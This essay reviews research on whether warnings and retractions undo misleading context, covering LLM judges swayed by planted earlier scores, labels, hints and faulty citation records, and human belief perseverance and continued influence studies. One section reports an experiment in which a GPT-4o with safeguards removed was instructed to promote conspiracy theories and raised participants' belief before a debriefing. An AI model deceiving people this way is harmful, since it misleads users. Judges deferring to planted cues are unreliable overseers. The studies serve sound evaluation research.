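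However, the warning had also raised the clean average, to 4.500. Exposure lowered that average by 0.457, slightly more than the 0.429 drop for the unwarned judge, so the residual share measured this way is 107%. The extra 7% could be chance. Combining the two published intervals by the usual approximation gives a range for the warning's effect, from shrinking the shift by 0.01 to enlarging it by 0.07.

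The warning made the judge more lenient in general, which brought the exposed average back above the pass mark of 4. In practice, this would have seemed to help, but a more lenient judge may also pass answers that deserve to fail.

After the warning, the judge stopped following the earlier score but still marked the answer down when one was present. On the line fitted to the unwarned grades, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the grade by about 0.8 points and an earlier 3.9 lowered it by almost nothing. After the warning, each lowered it by about 0.46. The last column of the table shows another way to misread the test. Many anchoring experiments compare a high anchor with a low one and have no arm without an anchor. By that measure the warning would look like a complete success, because the warned judge gave the same grade whatever the earlier score was.

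These results come from one model grading one text, so they show how a test can mislead but not how warnings usually perform. Some support comes from a study by Lou and Sun, cited by Kapetanovic and colleagues, in which telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore an anchor did not fully remove its effect on numerical estimates.

### Labels instead of grades

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to choose a label. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns. People had already labelled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited, so the researchers could check the verdicts. An older classifier had labelled 219 of the messages correctly, and for each of these the researchers planted a wrong label as the earlier verdict.

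Without a warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% in the clean arm to 68.5% in the exposed arm. It switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly in the clean arm. With the warning, it labelled 163 messages correctly in both arms, so there was no net loss. It still switched from the correct label to the planted one on seven messages, and since the total did not change, at least seven others must have gone from wrong to right. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy with the warning runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a loss more than half as large as the original one is still possible.

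The warning was less effective on the other 222 messages, which the older classifier had mislabelled. For these, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the classifier's actual mistake. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake 65.8% of the time without seeing it and 81.5% of the time after seeing it, a rise of 15.8 points before rounding. With the warning, the rise was 7.7 points, so about half the effect remained. GPT-4.1 tended to make these mistakes anyway, and an earlier verdict may be harder to disregard when it agrees with the judge's own inclination.

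The results for grades and labels may conflict less than they seem to. In both tests, the warning weakened the judge's bias towards the particular score or label it had seen. On the summarisation text, the judge still graded more harshly, whatever score it had seen. A judge choosing among three labels has less room to be slightly harsher, so the same reaction might not show.

### Changed labels that do not follow the cue

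A cue can also change a model's verdicts without moving them towards the answer it suggests. Omar and colleagues had thirteen models label phrases as figurative or literal, each shown with a picture that the models were told to ignore. The researchers expected the labels to move towards the reading in the picture. A picture of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led a model to different labels, only 37% of the differences were towards the reading shown, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

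Many of the changes were small. The models could choose among four labels, including "fully figurative" and "weak figurative". Among the seven models that agreed best with human annotators, 71% of the label differences between the two pictures did not involve a switch between figurative and literal. The picture seems to have changed borderline choices, much as rewording the prompt might.

The results don't show how much the order to ignore the picture helped. The models labelled each sentence without a picture under only one version of each prompt, so the change of about 20% combines the effects of the picture and the added paragraph. Deleting that paragraph also changed some labels. However, Omar and colleagues report the same pattern when they showed the pictures without the paragraph, so the picture has an effect of its own, and the order did not cancel it.

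This kind of influence would be hard to correct by telling a judge that the picture shows the wrong reading. That correction gives the judge a reason not to follow the picture, but these judges were already not following it.

### Telling the judge that its record has gaps

Neither of these experiments told the judge that the material was wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) came closer in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* Their judges checked whether an answer cited a technical standards document for the internet that was still in force. The publisher records when one of these numbered documents replaces another, so the right verdict is known.

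The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer document. The researchers removed sentences stating that one had replaced the other, so the judges had to infer it. In most conditions, the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 answers that cited a replaced document, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line described the old document as "in force". Other versions of the prompt omitted the same replacements but worded the line as "no replacement recorded", gave it a heading that called it an unverified note from an automated tagger, or added a warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

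The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | "In force" with warning | Residual share after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 62% |

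Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, and in most of the misses the judge passed the answer without comment. Even with the true entry "No replacement recorded", the judges missed most of the citations. When Shah and colleagues later let the judges report conflicts between the record and the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 answers but still did not report that the cited document had been replaced. The other judges rarely or never reported such conflicts.

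The warning restored the catches for three of the four judges, but 24 cases are too few to establish full recovery. Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude caught 17 citations without the record and 17 with the warning, 16 of them the same.

The warning also brought back the judges' false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers that cited a document a newer one had amended but not replaced. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro to six. With the record, which was correct about these documents, neither objected to any. When the warning was added, they again objected to eight and six. A judge warned that its record has gaps should give the words "in force" less weight, but still some. GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem to have given them none, as if they had been told to ignore the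 record.

Shah and colleagues did not test the warning without the record, the condition that exposed the problem in the summarisation test. Their results on other answers partly make up for this. With or without the warning, the judges almost never objected when an answer cited an old document for a date before its replacement existed, so the warning did not simply make them more likely to find fault.

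This warning is the closest any of these experiments comes to a retraction, but the judge learned only that the record might omit replacements, not that this particular line was wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues never told GPT-4.1 that the earlier score was random or mistaken, and Omar and colleagues told their models only that the picture should not count. For jurors, the reason for ignoring evidence made a large difference. Shah and colleagues suggest that their warning may have worked better than the one about earlier scores because it named a specific, true defect, or because the judge could see the contradicting evidence. Testing this would require keeping the same earlier score and changing only the reason for ignoring it.

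### Asking models to look for hints

In Mehta (2026), *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, having models identify anything suspicious before they answered appeared to make matters worse. Mehta put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a tag marking an answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually right believes it. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In one condition, the models had to check the question for hints, describe any they found and say whether they would follow or ignore them.

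In an experiment with 660 trials, models chose the hinted answer 29.5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 53.2% of the time when they had to look for hints. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Mehta's explanation is that describing a hint makes it more prominent. A model that writes "the tag says the answer is B" adds another mention of B to its own context.

This result calls for caution because the models did not all answer the same questions in each condition, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. The models were also answering questions, not grading anything. Mehta asked them to decide whether to follow the hint, which made following it an acceptable choice. An order to ignore hints might have had a different effect.

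Mehta also reports that models claimed to see hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. This figure is less reliable because a program counted any reply that included words such as "hint" or "notice", so it may have counted replies saying that there were no hints. The rise to 53.2% does not have this problem, because it depends only on which answer the model chose.

### Judges that irrelevant material did not move

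In other experiments, material that judges should not use barely affected them. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Some requests contained recent slang or local references, and the researchers supplied notes explaining them. With the right notes, the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06 on requests with new slang. When the researchers shuffled the notes so that each request came with an explanation of something else, performance did not drop noticeably.

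Nobody told these judges to ignore the shuffled notes, so they seem to have recognised on their own that the notes were irrelevant. Some individual verdicts may still have changed. Alloula and colleagues report that, on the multilingual requests, judges kept their verdict on more than 70% of items when notes were added, so the notes could have changed about as many verdicts as Omar and colleagues found with pictures. The notes also did not suggest a verdict. An explanation of an unrelated slang word has no bearing on whether a request is safe, whereas an earlier score of 1 is an opinion on the answer being graded.

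The judges' steadiness may also partly reflect a general resistance to changing their verdicts. Alloula and colleagues gave the same judges altered definitions of safety, such as one that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers renamed "safe" and "unsafe" as categories 1 and 2 and left the rules alone, the judges followed the new rules more than twice as well. They were evidently able to apply the new rules, but kept using their own definition of safety when the categories had their usual names. A judge like this may resist both misleading context and the message that corrects it. The judges that changed their verdicts most in response to helpful notes also tended to change them most in response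 to irrelevant ones.

Legal experiments compare models with people more directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In the case, a military commander appealed his conviction for aiding war crimes. One version said he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the other said he showed no remorse and mocked the court. The appeal depended on a point of law, so his character should not have mattered. The experimenters also varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction.

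The federal judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the earlier decision had no significant effect on them. Across 100 decisions, GPT-4o followed the earlier decision, and whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier decision supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the federal judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

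Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it was given summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that the cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full. When they asked it to take sympathy into account, its response mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work and stated that this did not reduce his guilt. So, at least in that version, the model had the information and gave it no weight.

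This resistance did not always hold. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of the federal judges' tendency. The researchers also ran four other models on the complete documents, each at two levels of randomness. Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected the results in four of those eight tests, and in one of the four the sympathetic defendant fared worse.

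*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a case about which of two states' laws applied to a car accident, where one state capped damages at $250,000. GPT-5 reached the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the decisions by 61 federal judges. Which side was more sympathetic did not affect GPT-5's answers, but it did not detectably affect the judges' decisions either, so this is not evidence that the model ignores something people cannot.

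The damages cap is a better example. The injured woman's losses came to $750,000, and the federal judges seemed reluctant to leave her with a third of that. They applied the law with the cap 31% of the time, though it was the expected answer 46% of the time. GPT-5 applied it at exactly the expected rate. That does not necessarily make GPT-5 the better judge, because the legal test left some discretion in half the versions, and Posner and Saran doubt that all the human judges' departures were errors.

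### Evidence in a different order

Some influences cannot be removed by leaving out information. For example, all the evidence in a trial may be relevant, but a judge has to read it in some order, and that order should not affect the verdict. Researchers cannot test a condition with no order, so they compare the verdicts from one order with those from the other.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The study repeated an earlier experiment on people, who gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. The order had a strong effect on GPT-4o and a weaker one on GPT-5.2.

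In some trials, the researchers also had the models give a rating after the first passage. This affected GPT-4o's final rating, though not in the way it affected people's, and the effect on GPT-5.2 was again smaller. Asking an evaluator that works in stages for a provisional verdict can therefore change its final one, even if nobody supplies false information. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or explicit justification did not reliably remove either effect.

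### Why some cues have less effect

The difference between these results may partly reflect how the judges gave their verdicts. A small influence can shift a grade on a five-point scale without being strong enough to change a choice between two outcomes. Llama-3.2-3B's average grade fell by a quarter of a point after it saw an earlier score, but its pass rate fell by only three percentage points. The legal experiments may have missed small effects for this reason. When the earlier decision supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs with a sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 with an unsympathetic one, so the verdicts would not have revealed a slight leaning towards one defendant. The probabilities that the model gave to each outcome could have shown it, as they did for GPT-4.1's grades.

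The cue's apparent relevance also seems to matter. Cues that looked like answers to the judge's question, such as an earlier score or a line reading "in force", had more consistent effects than a defendant's remorse or an explanation of unrelated slang. Shah and colleagues mention a similar result for code auditors, which missed more faults after false assurances from an analysis tool.

But models don't follow every hint that looks like evidence, and it is hard to predict which sources will sway them from what a person would trust. In another of Mehta's experiments, models chose the wrong answer 41% of the time when a hint attributed it to a textbook and 45% of the time when it came from a user who was usually right. They chose it only 9% of the time when the hint said that 87% of people had picked it, and 8% of the time when a system message confirmed it. Shah and colleagues also cite a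 study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

Newer models have done better in several of these tests. GPT-5.2 was less sensitive than GPT-4o to the order of evidence. In the car accident case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so half the time. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where both people lived in every version, even when the rule required the other state's law. Kapetanovic and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both of their warning tests, so a newer judge might respond differently to the warning. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

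Still, newer models are not always harder to mislead. Shah and colleagues cite work by Molfetta and colleagues in which larger models appeared more likely to defer to false legal sources that looked authoritative. And although Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes in the car accident case, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 22 of 23 outdated citations that it could otherwise catch when the record listed the cited documents as in force. Both Gemini results would make sense if these models follow whatever the task presents as authoritative. That would help when the authority states the law correctly and hurt when it is a record with missing entries.

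## Why people keep believing after the evidence is withdrawn

An order to ignore an earlier score leaves open the possibility that the score was right. Psychologists have long studied a more complete correction, in which people learn that the information was invented. Many psychology experiments depend on deceiving participants, and research ethics requires the experimenter to explain the deception afterwards in a debriefing. This is close to an ideal retraction, because the person who made up the falsehood explains how they did it. Some participants may still doubt the debriefing because they have just learned that the experimenter lied and may expect another trick, as Greenspan and Loftus point out in *What happens after debriefing?* (2021). But most seem to accept what they hear, and many keep part of the false belief anyway.

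### Debriefing and belief perseverance

The best-known demonstration comes from *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which reports two experiments with 204 female high school and university students. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy, and then received scores unrelated to their answers. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a Changing Minds reference page on the study, a third of the students heard that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. The experimenter later told some of them that the scores were random and had been fixed in advance.

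The students understood and accepted this explanation, but those given high invented scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those given low ones. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, which means keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues found that students who watched a participant receive her score and then heard the debriefing also kept their first impression of her ability. Pride or hurt feelings therefore cannot fully explain the effect, because these observers received no scores themselves.

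Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they described perseverance to students and warned them that a false impression can outlast the evidence for it. According to Greenspan and Loftus's summary, this removed the effect of the false scores more successfully than the standard debriefing, which tells a student only that her score meant nothing. If she has since remembered times when she read other people well, those memories still seem to support her belief that she is good at it. The process debriefing gives her a reason to distrust those memories too.

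Greenspan and Loftus tested whether debriefing people corrects false memories. In their first study, 373 students watched a 45-second video of a theft and answered questions about it. Some questions contained false details, describing a woman's grey jacket as red and a stolen wallet as a camera. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some students still reported the false details. In a second study, with 439 people, they tried a fuller debriefing that explained how memory errors occur. The false details lost their effect when this debriefing also named them. Someone told only that a few questions were misleading can't tell which memories to discard.

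A person can also keep a memory without believing it. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment by Henry Otgaar and colleagues, who used suggestive interviews to convince people they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. After the debriefing, more than half of those who had formed the false memory gave it up. Another 38% still had the images but no longer believed the ride had happened, and only one person still believed it.

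### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, suggested that beliefs survive the loss of their evidence because people explain what they learn, and the explanation then supports the belief without the original facts. Their example is a scientist who works out why early humans might have lived in a certain region. If the fossils that prompted the theory turn out to be worthless, the scientist's reasons for expecting people to have lived there still sound good.

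To test this, they gave Stanford students two invented case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Each case included the firefighter's answers to five questions, each with a risky and a cautious choice. Half the students read that the successful firefighter took risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and the other half read the reverse. In the first experiment, all these students wrote a one-page explanation of the relationship they had found. Two-thirds of them then learned that the researchers had made up the relationship, that other students had read the opposite, and that the researchers themselves did not know whether risk-takers made better firefighters.

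The second experiment varied whether students wrote an explanation before the debriefing. At the end of both experiments, students predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. The table shows the predicted percentage for successful firefighters minus that for unsuccessful ones. The last column shows the difference between students who had read opposite stories, which would be zero if the debriefing had removed all influence of the cases.

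| Condition | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained, not debriefed | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Experiment 1: explained, debriefed | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, not debriefed | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, debriefed | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 2: explained, debriefed | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

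In the first experiment, 71% of the gap remained after the debriefing. Students who never saw the cases averaged 19.4, and the debriefed students on both sides were still some way from that figure. In the second experiment, 45% of the gap remained among students who had not written an explanation and 84% among those who had. The effect of writing was statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues combined this measure with two others, though each condition had only ten students.

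The second experiment had no group of students who wrote an explanation but received no debriefing, so writing may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing rather than made it harder to correct. The first experiment makes this less likely, because the gap among undebriefed students who had written explanations was only 52.7. Explaining the cases probably made the belief harder to correct.

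The content of the explanations also fits the theory. Some students wrote about firefighters in general, for example that a good one has to brave danger to reach people trapped in a burning building, or weighs the risks before acting. Others only pointed out that the successful man in the case had chosen more of the risky options. Only the general reasons still apply after the case turns out to be fictitious. In the first experiment, the students who gave general reasons held on to their beliefs more strongly. The second experiment showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. When the researchers interviewed students afterwards, none doubted the debriefing. They thought it was beside the point, because the relationship they had found seemed correct anyway.

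Keeping a belief after its evidence is withdrawn may be reasonable. An invented case can lead someone to think of a real reason for the belief, and that reason still holds after they learn the case was invented. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but point out that students who read opposite stories became confident of opposite conclusions. Each had looked for reasons on only one side. An evaluator that reads a false low score and then lists an answer's weaknesses could be in the same position. The weaknesses may be real even though the score was false, but the evaluator might have looked harder for strengths if the score had been high.

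### The warehouse fire

The students in these experiments formed a general belief about themselves or about firefighters. Other researchers have studied how people use a retracted fact when they explain a single event. In 1988, the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised a story about a warehouse fire for this purpose. Many experiments have used it since, including one described by Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*. It works as follows:

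1. Participants read thirteen short messages from the investigation, one to a page, and may not turn back. An early message reports that the fire may have started with a short circuit in the wiring of a closet.
2. The next message says that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In the clean arm, it says that the closet was empty.
3. Other messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which burning paint and gas would explain.
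4. In the corrected arm, the police investigator reports that the closet had actually been empty before the fire.
5. Participants write down what they remember and spend ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answer ten questions about stated facts and ten that require inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. At the end, they say whether they noticed any corrections.

A coder who does not know which version each person read counts the answers that blame the paint, the cylinders or careless storage. Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when people who remember the retraction still use the retracted cause.

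Johnson and Seifert used the story to test one explanation for the effect, that readers draw many conclusions from the paint before the correction arrives and then fail to find and revise them all. If so, an immediate correction should work better, because readers have had little time to draw conclusions. In the experiment, which had 64 students, it did not. Students who had read about the paint gave an average of 4.0 answers based on it when the correction came in the next message and 3.5 when it came several messages later, a difference that was not significant. Students in the clean arm gave 1.3. More than 90% of the corrected students remembered the correction, so many of them were apparently using the paint to explain details they read after learning that it was never there.

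In a second paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert asked whether giving people another cause would help them stop relying on the retracted one. After the retraction, some students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson. The table shows the average number of answers that blamed the paint and gas, and the number of times students mentioned these materials without saying they had not been there.

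| What students read | Answers blaming paint and gas | Mentions of the materials |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| No paint or gas, signs of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bare retraction had almost no effect. With the last row as the clean arm, the residual share is (4.14 − 2.10) / (4.32 − 2.10), or 92%. That row includes signs of arson, so it doesn't exactly match the bare retraction, but 4.14 is so close to 4.32 that any plausible clean value would give a share of about 90%. When the retraction came with arson as a replacement explanation, the residual share fell to 23%.

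However, whether the replacement worked depends on what the researcher counts. It hardly changed how often students mentioned the paint and gas, and 93% of the effect remained by that count. The students given another cause mostly stopped using the materials to explain the fire, but still mentioned them as though they had been in the closet.

*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the basic experiment with 44 French speakers. For each question, participants divided ten points among four possible answers instead of writing their own. As before, those who had read the retracted message gave more points to the false cause than those who never saw it. The sample was small, but the original 1994 effect was very large, at about one and a half standard deviations.

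Laurent and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers gave their control group the correction without the earlier false message. These readers learned only that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, yet they mentioned the paint and gas as often as readers who had seen both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that the correction itself influenced readers by exposing them to the false idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that the result could just as well mean that the correction removed all the influence of the original message.

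Language models could take the same test with little change. An evaluator might read an incident log in which an agent is blamed for a failure in an early entry and the claim is withdrawn in a later one. The test would need Connor Desai and Reimers's extra arm, with the withdrawal alone. It should also count mentions of the accusation separately from explanations that use it, because a model that reports an accusation and its withdrawal has not necessarily relied on the accusation.

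### A gap in the story, or a correction that doesn't come to mind

Psychologists have two main accounts of continued influence. On the gap account, people build a mental model of an event and want it to be complete. Retracting the cause of the fire leaves the smoke and explosions unexplained. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) explain that people may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. On the retrieval account, the false claim and the correction both stay in memory and compete. A question about the explosions brings gas cylinders to mind, and the person must also recall the correction to avoid citing them in the answer.

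The usual argument for the gap account is that a correction works better when it supplies a replacement cause, because arson can explain the fire once the paint is ruled out. But the retrieval account can explain this result too, since arson might come to mind more easily than an empty closet when someone asks why the fire was so intense.

In another experiment in the 1993 paper, Johnson and Seifert had some students read that the alarm came from the manager of a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. When asked directly, 80% of these students remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers based on those materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave an average of 3.88 such answers without a correction and 3.40 with one. Students therefore used the materials in their answers when the materials could have caused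 the fire, not simply because they remembered them.

Recall of the correction gives the gap account some further support. Of the students who received only the retraction, 95% recalled it, compared with 75% of those who also read about arson, yet the second group relied on the paint less. A simple version of the retrieval account would predict less reliance on the paint in the group with better recall. But a student who remembers the correction when asked about it may still not think of it while answering a question about smoke, and a student who remembers the arson hardly needs to think of the correction.

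Later work has not settled why people keep believing retracted information. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) describes two brain-imaging studies that support different explanations. In the first, retractions produced different activity from other messages in regions that help to combine information, but only while people were reading them and not when they later recalled them. This suggested that people had failed to build the correction into the story. The follow-up found no difference during reading and pointed to a failure of retrieval.

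Sanderson and colleagues then tried a behavioural test. People tend to remember what happens in different places as separate events, so moving to another room before reading a retraction should make it harder to combine with the earlier report. The gap account therefore predicts that the false report will have more continued influence after a room change. In the first experiment, with 112 students, physically changing rooms made no difference. In the second, which used virtual rooms, changing rooms reduced the false report's influence. Perhaps the change of place made the correction easier to recall separately from the falsehood, as the retrieval account suggests, but one null result and one unexpected difference are weak evidence.

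Judgements of people are harder for the gap account to explain. Mickelberg and colleagues had participants read 27 statements about a man called John, one of which described a bad act, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife. After a retraction, the false statement still influenced judgements of John in one experiment but had no remaining influence in two others. An impression of someone does not depend on a single cause, so a retraction may not leave a gap in it. But the researchers had deliberately added a fact that the bad act would explain, such as John visiting a marriage therapist with his wife, and this did not reliably preserve the effect.

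The two accounts could both be partly right. The shop experiment is good evidence that people turn to a retracted claim because it explains something, but none of these results shows whether they never properly revised the story or forgot the revision when they needed it. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that giving people a detailed warning about continued influence in advance reduced their reliance on outdated information but did not eliminate it.

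### How large the effect is

The size of the remaining influence varies a great deal between studies. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 sets of results with 6,878 participants, measuring effects in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales. False information shifted beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, corrections moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and 0.75 to 1.06 remained. Roughly a quarter to under half of the initial shift therefore remained, but this is only a rough guide because the averages may not come from the same experiments.

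Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining effect. It was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both reviews found that misinformation still has some influence after it is corrected, but the earlier estimate is seven to ten times larger. The difference probably reflects which studies and measures they pooled, and it means that neither average predicts individual cases well.

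How effective corrections appear depends on the comparison. In an earlier review of false claims about science, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin reported an average "debunking effect" of 0.19, which did not differ significantly from zero. Some researchers concluded that corrections of scientific claims do nothing. L. H. Butler and colleagues objected that the number mixed two different effects. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the calculation but explain that it combined the belief that corrections removed, counted as positive, with the belief that remained, counted as negative. An effect of zero would therefore mean that a correction removed about as much false belief as it left. Taken separately, the corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50).

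Only 28% of the experiments in that review could show both whether a correction had helped and whether the misinformation still had some effect. Another 45% could show only the first, and 27% only the second. The published results on the two questions also seemed skewed in opposite directions. Chan and Albarracin suggest that researchers who study corrections avoid publishing ones that fail, while researchers who study persistence avoid publishing cases where little persists. If so, the published studies overstate both how well corrections work and how much misinformation persists.

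The reviews are more consistent about what makes corrections work. According to Walter and Tukachinsky, a correction works better if it is coherent, fits the audience's worldview and comes from the source of the original falsehood. It works less well if that source was credible, if people heard the falsehood several times, or if time passed before the correction. The finding about delay seems to conflict with the warehouse experiment, where an immediate correction worked no better than a later one, but the delay there was only a few pages of reading.

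Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons to support them, as the firefighter experiment would predict. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much larger effect on claims invented for an experiment (a correlation of 0.48) than on real-world false claims (0.14). Participants have no prior opinion about a fictitious closet, but someone who believes a false claim about vaccines has probably heard it before and can give reasons for it. Corrections were also less effective in politics than in health.

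Giving people something to replace the falsehood also helps outside the laboratory story. The American Psychological Association concludes in its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. Such an explanation can discredit a claim by showing how the error arose, without offering another cause or saying what is true instead.

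### Correcting a conspiracy theory that a chatbot promoted

The most complete recovery in recent studies came after a chatbot had deliberately misled people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the first study, of 1,092 participants, the model was a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Average belief started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

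The participants whom the model had tried to persuade of the theory then learned in a debriefing that it had misled them. In a second conversation, another copy of the model rebutted every specific false claim from the first. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second study, with 814 participants and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 after the debriefing and ended 3.2 below its starting level.

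The debriefing gave people new evidence against the theories, 91% of which an automated fact-check rated false. Belief could therefore fall below its starting level without people having overcorrected, and even if the false arguments still had some influence. To test for either, Costello and colleagues would have needed a comparison group that received the rebuttals without ever hearing the false arguments, which they did not have.

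The participants who heard only arguments against the theory are a rough substitute. They ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while the misled and debriefed participants ended 5.8 below. If the debriefing was as persuasive as those arguments, about 6.3 of the original 13.6 points (46%) may have remained. But the debriefing answered particular claims instead of making the best general case against the theory, so it may have been less persuasive. In that case, much less than 46% could have remained, or none.

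Even so, the debriefing reversed the rise in belief, whereas the bare retraction in the warehouse story did little to reverse belief in the false cause. One likely reason is that the debriefing addressed each false claim specifically, as Greenspan and Loftus's successful debriefing did. It also often offered an alternative to the claim. One participant, for example, came to believe almost completely that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft. After the second conversation explained that the trails in the sky were condensation, the participant's belief fell from 99 to 10. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, but it shows how a correction can explain the same observation that had made the theory seem plausible.

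The source and timing of the correction probably also helped. It came soon after the falsehoods, from another copy of the same model, and learning that the first conversation had been deceptive gave people a reason to distrust everything in it. Mock jurors discounted evidence for a similar reason when a lawyer questioned why the prosecution had introduced it. The participants also started out undecided, so most had no firm position to defend.

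The experiment cannot show which of these features mattered, because everyone in the debriefed group received all of them. The beliefs may also have been easier to correct than those in the firefighter study, because the chatbot supplied most of the arguments and the debriefing could go through its false claims one by one. If participants had first written down their own reasons for believing the theory, they might have kept those reasons, because the debriefing would not have addressed them.

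## How withdrawn text keeps acting inside a language model

When a language model answers, the withdrawn words are still in its context alongside the retraction, and they can affect the answer because the model processes both.

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes two lists of numbers for the token, called the key and the value. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value holds the information they draw. According to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), the standard practice is to store the keys and values of every past token at every layer.

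For each new token, the model computes a query and compares it with all the stored keys. *DropKV* (2026) gives the usual formula. For a query q, keys kᵢ of length d and values vᵢ, the weight on token i and the resulting output are

pᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q / √d) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q / √d)  and  a = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ.

This operation is called attention, and each layer runs many copies of it, called attention heads, in parallel. The weights add up to 1, and none is exactly zero.

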